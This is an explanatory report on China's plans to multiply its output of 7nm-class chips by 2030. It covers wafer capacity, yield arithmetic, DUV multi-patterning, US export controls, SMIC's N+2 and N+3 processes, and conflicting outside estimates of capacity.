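# China's plans to multiply output of 7nm-and-below chips by 2030

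## Wafers, nodes and yield: how chip capacity is counted

Chinese chipmakers, with strong state backing, plan to raise output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, sources told Nikkei Asia in February 2026 for *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. One source said they also aim to add another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. The figures drew attention because US export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and because a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity was holding back Chinese designers of artificial intelligence (AI) chips.

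### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon. Plants that make advanced chips use 300mm (12-inch) wafers, while many older plants use 200mm (8-inch) ones. Machines build many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, layer by layer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A die then goes into a package, which protects it and connects it to a circuit board.

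The word "chip" can mean a bare die or a finished package, and the two give different counts. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip from 2025, holds two logic dies in one package, so a wafer yields half as many 910Cs as working dies. Most leading AI chips also contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic dies. Memory companies make HBM on separate production lines, so a count of logic wafers leaves it out.

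Most companies that design advanced chips own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), processes around 1.3 million wafers a month across its old and new lines, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), based in Shanghai, is the largest in China and third in the world behind TSMC and Samsung, with about 5.3% of the world market in 2025. SMIC ranks itself second in its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) because it counts only "pure-play" foundries, which excludes Samsung because Samsung also makes chips of its own design. Hua Hong, the second-largest foundry in China and sixth in the world, made older kinds of chips until it recently joined the push into advanced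 ones.

Huawei, the telecoms-equipment and phone maker, is the most important customer for China's advanced production lines. Its design arm, HiSilicon, develops the Ascend AI chips and the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. The research organisation Epoch AI describes Huawei as China's leading AI chip designer.

SMIC says it first makes a small trial batch of a new design, then moves to a stage it calls risk production, in which it improves the process and expands capacity for the product, and only then mass-produces the chip to the customer's orders. A plant can therefore have its machines installed for some time before it produces many usable chips.

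### What a node name means

Foundries improve their manufacturing process in generations called nodes. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), and the number falls with each generation, from 10nm to 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. A smaller number means more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into each square millimetre of silicon.

The "7nm" in a process name is a label and does not measure any part of the chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut open a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's densest process. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, report that its most tightly packed metal wires repeat every 32.5nm and its transistor gates every 57nm, both far more than 7nm. They class the process as third-generation 7nm, while some of Nikkei Asia's sources call the technology "five-nanometer-like".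 A single spacing is also a poor way to rank two makers. Intel's 18A process has a wider minimum wire spacing than SMIC's, at 36nm, but STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that SMIC has not overtaken Intel.

"7nm-class" is a safer term for a process that packs transistors about as tightly as the 7nm generation TSMC introduced in 2018. TSMC has since moved on to 2nm, three generations later. The industry generally counts 10nm and below as advanced, and 28nm and above as mature.

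### Lithography, DUV and EUV

Lithography draws the circuit on the wafer. A machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and projects a reduced image of it onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then remove part of the coating, and etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath. The plant repeats this process dozens of times, layer by layer, to make an advanced chip.

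Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, gives figures for two kinds of light in *Light and lasers*. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light from an argon-fluoride laser has a wavelength of 193nm and can print features as small as 38nm. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5nm, more than 14 times shorter, but is far harder to produce. Inside the machine, a generator ejects droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second.

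Only ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. Chinese plants therefore make 7nm-class chips with immersion DUV. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by ASML engineers Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, explains that the light's 193nm wavelength is much larger than the features it has to draw, so the plant needs several masks and passes to finish one pattern, a technique called multi-patterning. Each pass takes up machine time and, as heise online points out, adds defects.

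### Why the trade counts wafers per month

The chip industry measures a plant's capacity by the number of wafers it can start or process in a month. Capacity is hard to state in chips because die area varies from customer to customer. On a given process, a wafer goes through much the same sequence of machines whether it carries 80 large dies or several hundred small ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, for example, gives SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below in thousands of wafers per month.

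The time unit of a wafer figure is easily dropped, but it matters because 100,000 wafers a month is 1.2 million a year. The republished text of the Nikkei Asia report gives no time unit beside its wafer figures, so the "per month" in some retellings, such as Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, is an interpretation.

Capacity is how much the installed machines could process, and output is how much they do process. Output divided by capacity is the utilisation rate, which at SMIC reached 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026)). Hua Hong's rate was nearly 103% in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The rate can exceed 100% because capacity is an estimate, and a busy plant can process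 more than estimated. A new plant's output is usually below its capacity because engineers need time to tune the machines.

SMIC reports its capacity in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch (300mm) wafer as 2.25 wafers, the ratio of the two areas. Its monthly capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.117 million wafers on that count, or roughly 496,000 300mm wafers. This covers every node SMIC offers, including mature ones.

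### How many dies fit on a wafer

Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of the die gives too high an answer, because rectangles do not tile a circle and the dies that hang over the rim are lost. The usual estimate, which the industry site AnySilicon sets out, subtracts a correction for the edge:

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here N is the number of whole dies, d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. In the correction, πd is the wafer's circumference and √(2A) is the diagonal of a square die, so the term approximates the number of dies that the rim cuts through. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, checked several such formulas against exact counts and worked out coefficients that make them more accurate for dies of different sizes and shapes.

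A large AI die makes a good first example. The computing die of Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22mm, or about 665 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. A 300mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 106 such dies if nothing went to waste. The edge correction takes away 26 and leaves about 80. (Using the true diagonal of this rather long rectangle gives 81. The narrow lanes where the saw runs, and a few unusable millimetres at the rim, would cost a few dies more.)

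### How many of them work

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Stray particles, flaws in the printed pattern and uneven films can all ruin a die, and a more mature process has fewer of them. The simplest model, in IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*, is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. The model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one is enough to spoil a die. A die of area A then collects A·D defects on average, and e^(−A·D) is the probability that it collects none.

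Suppose there is one defect for every 10 cm² of wafer, or 0.1 per cm². The AI die covers 6.65 cm², so A·D is 0.665 and the yield is 51%, or about 41 working dies out of 80. A phone processor is much smaller. STEEL Team and colleagues put Huawei's Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm² (1.4 cm²). The table compares the two dies on the same wafer, first at this defect density and then at twice it.

| | AI die (665 mm²) | Phone die (140 mm²) |
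|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a 300mm wafer | 80 | 449 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 51% | 87% |
| Working dies | 41 | 390 |
| Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | 26% | 76% |
| Working dies | 21 | 339 |

Doubling the defect density cuts the phone-chip maker's output by 13% and the AI-chip maker's by about half, because yield falls exponentially with die area. An AI die has 4.75 times the area of a phone die and works only if all of it is free of defects, so its yield is the phone die's yield raised to the power 4.75. A single defect also wastes 665 mm² of silicon on an AI die, compared with 140 mm² on a phone die. Including the AI dies' heavier losses at the wafer's edge, only 39% of the wafer's area ends up in working AI dies at 0.1 defects per cm², compared with 77% for phone dies.

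These figures are rough and probably understate the large die's yield a little. According to the technical note *Yield models*, the simple formula is accurate for dies of around a quarter of a square centimetre but tends to give too low a yield for big ones. UMBC's lecture *Economics* explains that real defects cluster. Several defects on one die do no more harm than one, so clustering leaves more of the other dies clean. A common refinement is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means tighter clustering. With α at 2, the yield of the AI die in the example rises from 51% to 56%.

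Foundries rarely publish their yields, so outsiders depend on leaks. In early 2025 Tsai and Li, of the trade publication DIGITIMES, relayed a Financial Times report that the Ascend 910C had reached a yield of nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. If those percentages refer to single dies of 665 mm², the simple formula gives a defect density of about 0.14 per cm², which Huawei would have to cut to about 0.08 to meet its goal. If they refer to finished two-die packages, they would imply a different defect density.

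An AI die contains many copies of the same computing core, so a chipmaker can sometimes salvage a flawed die by switching off the faulty cores and selling it as a slower part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the second generation of the Ascend 910 had fewer AI cores than the first. It suggested that either low yields had forced Huawei to leave some cores inactive, or Huawei had chosen a smaller die to get more dies from each wafer. The measured die of the 910B is far larger than the 456 mm² of the original, which points to inactive cores.

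Chipmakers can also compensate for a high defect rate by making smaller dies and putting more of them in a package. Lithography limits a single die to about 850 mm², but a maker with a high defect rate has good reason to stay well below that. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship AI chip for 2026, uses two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C used two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. At 0.1 defects per cm², a wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, of which 96 work. That is 40% more working silicon than the same wafer would produce with the larger dies.

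## 2019 to 2024: export controls and China's first 7nm chips

Until 2020, Huawei could rely on TSMC rather than a Chinese plant for its best chips. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one on its first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on its 5nm process. The best production line at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, made 14nm chips at the time. US export controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC, while SMIC never received the EUV machine it had reportedly ordered. The two companies responded by making 7nm-class chips on older equipment.

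### How Huawei lost TSMC

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It cited criminal charges that Huawei had broken US sanctions on Iran. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), suppliers needed a licence to sell Huawei anything covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse one. This stopped direct sales of US chips, software and equipment. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because US rules covered foreign-made goods only in certain cases, such as when they contained enough American content.

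A second rule closed this route on 15 May 2020. It covered chips that a foreign foundry made to a Huawei design, if the plant's essential equipment was a product of certain US technology (Federal Register, 2020). Huawei could not simply take its designs elsewhere, because other foundries also used American equipment (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). Chips already in production could ship until 14 September. TSMC confirmed that it had stopped processing new Huawei orders on 15 May and planned to ship nothing to Huawei after the deadline. Huawei then put Qualcomm processors in its best phones, but export controls limited these processors to 4G.

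The rule applied only where the seller knew that the chips were for Huawei, which is hard to prove when a buyer orders through a shell company. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, and that it relied on this stockpile through 2024 and 2025. Ascend sales in those years are therefore a poor measure of how much SMIC could produce.

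### The missing EUV machine

SMIC might have had EUV too. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer that several news outlets identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the US could require its own licence only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and the Commerce Department found that they did not. US officials instead tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale, and in July 2019 the White House gave the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government decided not to renew it. Fortune (2024) attributes the block to US rules of 2019, but in Reuters' account no US rule applied to the machine. ASML kept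 shipping DUV equipment to China and expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, citing evidence of links with China's military industry. The restrictions were looser than those on Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV equipment. Officials would review license applications for other items case by case. One official told reporters that SMIC mostly made older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to start production at 10nm and below, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

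The word "uniquely" left a great deal of equipment on sale, because a machine that can make both 14nm and 7nm chips is not uniquely required for 7nm. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* noted in 2022 that almost all the equipment on SMIC's 14nm line could also make 7nm chips. It also criticised the department for granting export licences far too freely.

### How multi-patterning works

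SMIC therefore had immersion DUV scanners (lithography machines) and the accompanying etching and deposition equipment. Whether this equipment can make 7nm chips depends on how closely the scanners can print lines. Engineers measure this as pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next.

Closely spaced lines on a mask act as a diffraction grating and split the light into several beams. The closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to catch at least two of them, because the lines form on the wafer where the beams interfere. If the lines are too close, only one beam enters the lens and the wafer gets an even blur. The smallest pitch that one exposure can print is

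P = λ/(2·NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The best immersion scanners have an NA of 1.35, so the limit is 193/(2 × 1.35), or about 71nm. Real plants need some margin. ASML's figure of 38nm for the smallest feature corresponds to a pitch of 76nm, and STEEL Team and colleagues found that SMIC spaces some of the middle wiring layers in its phone chips at 80 to 82nm, where a single exposure still works.

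The densest layers of a 7nm-class chip are much tighter than that. STEEL Team and colleagues reported a pitch of about 40nm for the tightest wires on N6, a TSMC process derived from its original 7nm one. The fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current through each transistor, had a pitch of 34nm.

One way to print such a layer is to expose half of the lines at 80nm pitch, etch them, and then expose the other half in the gaps. This method is sensitive to misalignment. If lines and gaps should all be 20nm wide and the second exposure lands 3nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23nm.

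Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure by growing the extra lines on the sides of the first ones:

1. The scanner prints lines at 80nm pitch. Etching turns them into ridges of a temporary material, called mandrels, and trims each to a width of 20nm.
2. A deposition machine coats the whole surface with an even film 20nm thick, which covers the tops of the mandrels, their side walls and the floor between them.
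3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the side walls survives, so each mandrel now has a strip, called a spacer, on either side.
4. A different etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing. There are two for every line that the scanner printed, and the pitch is now 40nm.
5. The plant etches the layer underneath, with the spacers as a stencil.
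6. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Halving a 76nm pitch gives 38nm, which is still too coarse for the fins. Self-aligned quadruple patterning uses the first set of spacers as mandrels for a second set, which divides the original pitch by four. STEEL Team and colleagues deduced that SMIC uses this method to make the fins of N+3, a later process, with the scanner printing a pitch of 128nm, the first spacers halving it to 64nm and the second halving it again to 32nm.

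Multi-patterning takes extra time. Each cut needs its own mask, exposure and etch. If a layer needs one exposure for the lines and three for the cuts, a scanner can finish only a quarter as many wafers at that layer as it could with a single exposure. Forming the spacers takes no scanner time, but each round occupies deposition, etching and cleaning machines. A plant that relies on multi-patterning therefore needs more equipment to process the same number of wafers.

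Alignment errors also remain. The edge of each cut has to fall in the 20nm gap between two lines, so it can be off by at most 10nm, and less if the lines are uneven. Spacers add another error, because a mandrel that is 3nm too wide produces the same alternating gaps of 17 and 23nm as a misplaced exposure. Spacers also restrict chip designs, because they naturally form straight lines of a single width.

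Defects also accumulate with each extra pass. For illustration, if each one added 0.005 defects per cm², twenty extra passes would raise a process's defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per cm². That doubling cuts a manufacturer's output of large AI dies by about half.

It was known that 7nm chips could be made without EUV. TSMC's first 7nm process used none, as Jones (2022) pointed out in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*. It was uncertain whether SMIC could do the same, how soon, and with what yield.

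### The mining chip of 2022

In early 2020, the trade press was sceptical of reports that SMIC was preparing a 7nm process. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called them incorrect. Gu wrote that SMIC had only compared its next process, N+1, favourably with rivals' 7nm, and that a direct jump from 14nm to 7nm would have been "an extraordinary leap".

Two years later TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they work, bought a Bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa and examined the processor inside. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC appeared to have made the processor with 7nm technology. MinerVa said the chip had been in production since July 2021. If so, SMIC was making the chip about seven months after the US official said the company lacked the tools.

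Some disputed the process's 7nm label. Jones found that its transistors and wires were spaced as far apart as those in TSMC's 10nm process, or farther. SMIC made up for this by using shorter standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a circuit, and placing them closer together. The cells were six wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10nm process. This gave SMIC's process 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very similar to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights also relied on cell size when it put SMIC in the 7nm group, according to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. The process was N+1, which Gu had also written about.

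How much of it SMIC had copied is less clear. SemiAnalysis thought from the first images that it was a close copy of TSMC's 7nm, and TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities. Jones saw many differences too, including layout features more advanced than those in TSMC's first version. A teardown cannot confirm the title's claim about equipment because, as Abt explained for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, it shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but not which machines made them. SMIC very probably used ASML scanners, since Chinese ones were good enough only for the 28nm generation even in 2026, according to heise online.

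A mining chip is about the easiest product to start a new process with. MinerVa's had an area of 19.3 mm². At 0.5 defects per cm², five times the density in the earlier example, the simple yield formula gives 91% working dies at that size, compared with 50% for a 140 mm² phone processor and 4% for a 665 mm² AI die. The chip is also not evidence of a large production line. A wafer holds about 3,500 of them and each MinerVa machine used 360, so at 91% yield a thousand wafers would have supplied almost 9,000 machines. Abt expected SMIC's 7nm production to be "very limited".

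Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that some people in the industry had long known of finished designs for the process and fully expected the chip. Opinions differed on what SMIC could do next. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could expand 7nm production to very large volumes but probably could not go beyond 7nm without EUV. Jones considered a second-generation 7nm process a reasonable goal for 2023. He thought 5nm and even 3nm were possible in theory, because quadruple patterning can reach a pitch of 20nm, but only at rapidly rising cost.

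### The Mate 60 Pro

Jones's date for the second generation was right. Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023. It advertised satellite calls in the phone's specifications but gave no information about the processor's power. TechInsights took one apart within days and found that it ran on the Kirin 9000S, a new 7nm chip from SMIC, as Reuters reported in *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

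The Kirin 9000S was much stronger evidence than the mining chip. A phone's main processor combines computing cores, graphics, radio circuits and large amounts of on-chip memory, and the mining chip had left open whether SMIC's process could make dense memory. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second 7nm generation. It was the first process of its kind from a Chinese foundry in which TechInsights had seen all the elements of a full system-on-chip. The chip went into a mass-market flagship phone, so SMIC had to deliver it in quantity and on schedule. Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020 in the following years.

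The chip was still a step back from its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on a 5nm process. Later measurements by STEEL Team and colleagues imply that a standard cell in N+2 is 252nm high with gates every 63nm, compared with 240nm and 57nm in TSMC's N6, which makes SMIC's cell about 16% larger. The memory cells were also unusually large for a 7nm-class process. In 2025 SemiAnalysis still called SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor, and thought SMIC gave relatively little capacity to Ascend dies because small phone processors made better business sense.

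After the two teardowns, it was no longer plausible that withholding EUV would keep SMIC at 14nm. The controls could still affect how many wafers SMIC could process and what share of the dies worked, both of which depend heavily on the supply of other equipment.

### Wider controls and the rush to buy tools

The US had already begun to restrict that supply. In October 2022, less than three months after the MinerVa report, the Commerce Department moved from blacklisting particular companies to restricting exports to a whole class of factory. Under the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), US suppliers needed a licence to send items to any plant in China that made logic chips at 16nm, 14nm or smaller with modern transistors, such as those built on fins. Officials would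 normally refuse a licence if the plant had Chinese owners. Americans also needed a licence to support production at such plants. It no longer mattered whether a tool was uniquely required for 7nm. Suppliers could still sell to plants that made only older kinds of chips, and the rule did little to stop Japanese and Dutch companies from selling their own machines.

Those two countries matter because few other places make advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition machines, which multi-patterning uses heavily. Japan introduced controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion scanners that September, but ASML could keep delivering under existing licences until the end of the year. Fortune dates the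 Dutch controls to January 2024. Chinese buyers therefore had about nine months after the US rule to order from Japan and nearly fifteen months to take delivery from ASML.

In October 2023 the US tightened its rule on lithography. The 25% threshold had kept ASML's EUV machine out of US jurisdiction in 2019, but the new threshold for certain scanners was zero, so a single American part brought a machine under US control. The rule exempted exports from countries that controlled the same equipment themselves, which at that point only Japan did, according to JD Supra. The US also added more kinds of equipment to its list because chipmakers used them almost exclusively for 16nm, 14nm and smaller chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

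Even so, capable scanners stayed on sale. The limit for ASML's sales to China is an alignment accuracy of 1.5nm, according to heise online, while the best machines achieve less than 1nm. The limit allows ASML's NXT:1980 series, which SemiAnalysis considers perfectly capable of 7nm-class logic. In 2025 ASML could still sell it in China, even to certain SMIC plants. A machine that makes 28nm chips with one exposure per layer can make 7nm chips with several, so limiting scanners' precision can make advanced production slower and more expensive without preventing it.

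The delays between countries' controls gave Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment, as SemiAnalysis describes. The US announced its controls on a schedule, and buyers could usually guess what they would include. The US routinely exempted Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments followed about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies placed rush orders for several years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charged extra for fast delivery while their American competitors could not make those sales. Many key suppliers came to earn well over 40% of their revenue in China. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country.

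A ban on new sales does not affect machines already in Chinese plants, but those machines need spare parts and maintenance. Fortune reported that the US was pressing the Dutch government in 2024 to stop companies from servicing equipment they had sold before the Dutch controls began.

The last big package of controls in the period came on 2 December 2024. It covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and for the first time restricted exports of HBM to China. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM rule. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM that month, of the 11.4 million it supplied directly in total.

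The package also left out CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM memory chips, which had expected to be listed and had bought years' worth of tools during 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei, a still larger buyer, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from 2023. Huawei had spent almost nothing in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest customer. Much of this spending went into a network of new plants under other company names, not all of which were subject to export controls.

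## 2025: a denser process and conflicting estimates of capacity

In late 2025 Huawei launched its Mate 80 phones with a new processor, the Kirin 9030. Industry observers had guessed for months whether the chip would use a 5nm process, a 6nm one or an improved N+2, because SMIC had published no roadmap for anything denser. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology. N+3 was China's best process in production when the expansion plan came to light two months later. Outsiders disagreed much more about how many wafers SMIC could process at 7nm and below.

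### How dense N+3 is

TechInsights published its conclusion but shares the measurements only with subscribers. The fullest public figures come from STEEL Team and colleagues, who cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a process that uses EUV. The density for N+2 in the last row is calculated from the size of its standard cell.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
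|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |
| Pitch of the next wires up | 42nm | 38nm | 57nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The densities are based on the areas of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate and one that stores a single bit, so they do not depend on what a particular chip contains. By this measure, N+3 is 5% denser than N6 and 22% denser than N+2, SMIC's previous process. TSMC's 5nm process, at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, is 22% denser than N+3.

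SMIC made N+3 denser partly by rearranging its cells. In N+3, the electrical contact to each gate sits above the working part of the transistor, while in N6 it sits to the side, which makes the cell taller. Each N+3 transistor also has only two fins, compared with three or four in the first processes to use fins. Using fewer fins saves space but reduces the current each transistor can carry.

The rest came from finer wiring, where the lack of EUV hampers SMIC most. SMIC's lowest wires, at 32.5nm, need quadruple patterning, while TSMC's, at 40nm, need only double. The Kirin's lowest wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24nm, an unevenness typical of patterning with spacers. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, who expected "significant yield challenges" from the tightly spaced wires.

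The two laboratories describe the transistors differently. According to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement in the spacing of fins and gates. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the gates were 9.5% closer together than in N+2. By either account, the wiring changed more than the transistors, since the pitch of the lowest wires fell by 19%.

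Huawei used the extra density to fit more into the same area. The Kirin 9030 is almost exactly the same size as the Kirin 9020, but has one more mid-sized processor core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger on-chip memories. These memories take up about 19% less area for the same capacity, but part of that gain was SMIC catching up, because N+2's memory cells were unusually large.

### Why "5nm-like" is disputed

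The "five-nanometer-like" label that some of Nikkei Asia's sources use has some basis. N+3 is a clear step beyond N+2. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes SMIC and Huawei as working on a 5nm process without EUV. But TechInsights found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes, and the measured densities support that.

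STEEL Team and colleagues worked out what SMIC would have to change to match TSMC's 5nm density. A hypothetical N+4 would cut the cell height from 228 to 198nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54nm. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. They consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3.

Power efficiency is further behind than density. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. At similar power, the main core of Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on its 5nm process, is 57% faster at integer arithmetic. Much of this lead comes from Apple's design, which does 35% more work per clock cycle, and the rest comes from a 16% faster clock. The process probably also accounts for some of the 35%, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for each core. Huawei's core does about as much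 work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a design from 2021.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* ridicules headlines about a Chinese breakthrough. It puts SMIC six years behind the leaders, compared with four in 2023, because SMIC improved but TSMC improved faster. For the expansion plan, it matters that N+3 is a usable 7nm-class process but needs more machine time per wafer than TSMC's equivalent.

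### Estimates of capacity

SMIC does not publish its 7nm capacity, so the table gives outside estimates, in wafers per month. SemiAnalysis published its forecast in September 2025 and called it conservative. CSIS relied on unnamed people in industry and government. The estimates from three investment banks come from news reports. *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls* (Combs, 2025) quoted Jefferies, *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (Zafar) used a snippet of a Morgan Stanley report posted on social media, and Tom's Hardware quoted a UBS note to clients.

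| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC, 7nm | 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by year end | – | – |
| Jefferies, June 2025, in Combs | SMIC, "advanced node" | nearly 50,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 by year end | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, autumn 2025, in Zafar | SMIC, AI chips only | 7,000 | – | 18,000 at best |
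| UBS, early 2026, in Tom's Hardware | several Chinese "advanced" plants | 30,000–50,000 (possibly additions) | 50,000–60,000 (possibly additions) | 150,000–160,000 by year end (target) |

Even the higher figures for 2025 are small by world standards. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put world capacity for 7nm-and-below chips at 850,000 wafers per month in 2024, according to SMM's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028* (2025). SMIC's 45,000 would be about 5% of that.

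CSIS, Jefferies and SemiAnalysis roughly agree on a capacity of 45,000 to 50,000 wafers by the end of 2025. CSIS was reporting SMIC's target, and the other two published forecasts before the year was over, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. All three may also have heard the same target from the same group of suppliers. Nikkei Asia's sources put actual output at less than 20,000 wafers in February 2026.

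### How outsiders arrive at these numbers

One way to estimate capacity is to add up the equipment a chipmaker has bought, using customs records and suppliers' sales, and work out how many wafers each type of machine can handle. The type that can handle the fewest sets the limit. CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at two neighbouring Shanghai plants, SN1 (14nm chips) and SN2 (7nm chips). SN2 was processing only 20,000 because it lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, so an estimate based on scanners alone would have been far too high.

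The same problem came up again in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors that the company had bought some key machines before the supporting equipment and might be unable to set up production lines with them that year.

Counting imports also misses transfers of machines within China. According to CSIS, SMIC solved its shortage at SN2 by acquiring unused American equipment from two other chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's plant in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told the American suppliers that they would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14nm. The parties negotiated the transfer in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. SMIC's capacity could therefore rise without new imports, while the capacity of the plants that gave up the machines fell. Jefferies gave a similar account in June, in which the Chinese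 government inventoried the country's chipmaking tools and moved some to the companies best placed to use them.

Analysts can also estimate capacity from the floor area of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines, because it limits how many machines fit inside. Cleanrooms take a long time to build and are hard to hide. CSIS inferred from SMIC's public statements that SN2 had room for about 42,500 wafers a month, so the target of 50,000 meant either that SN1 would also make 7nm chips or that SMIC had found a way to fit more capacity into SN2. But a finished cleanroom may stand half empty for a year or more, so floor area is a better guide to maximum capacity than to current capacity.

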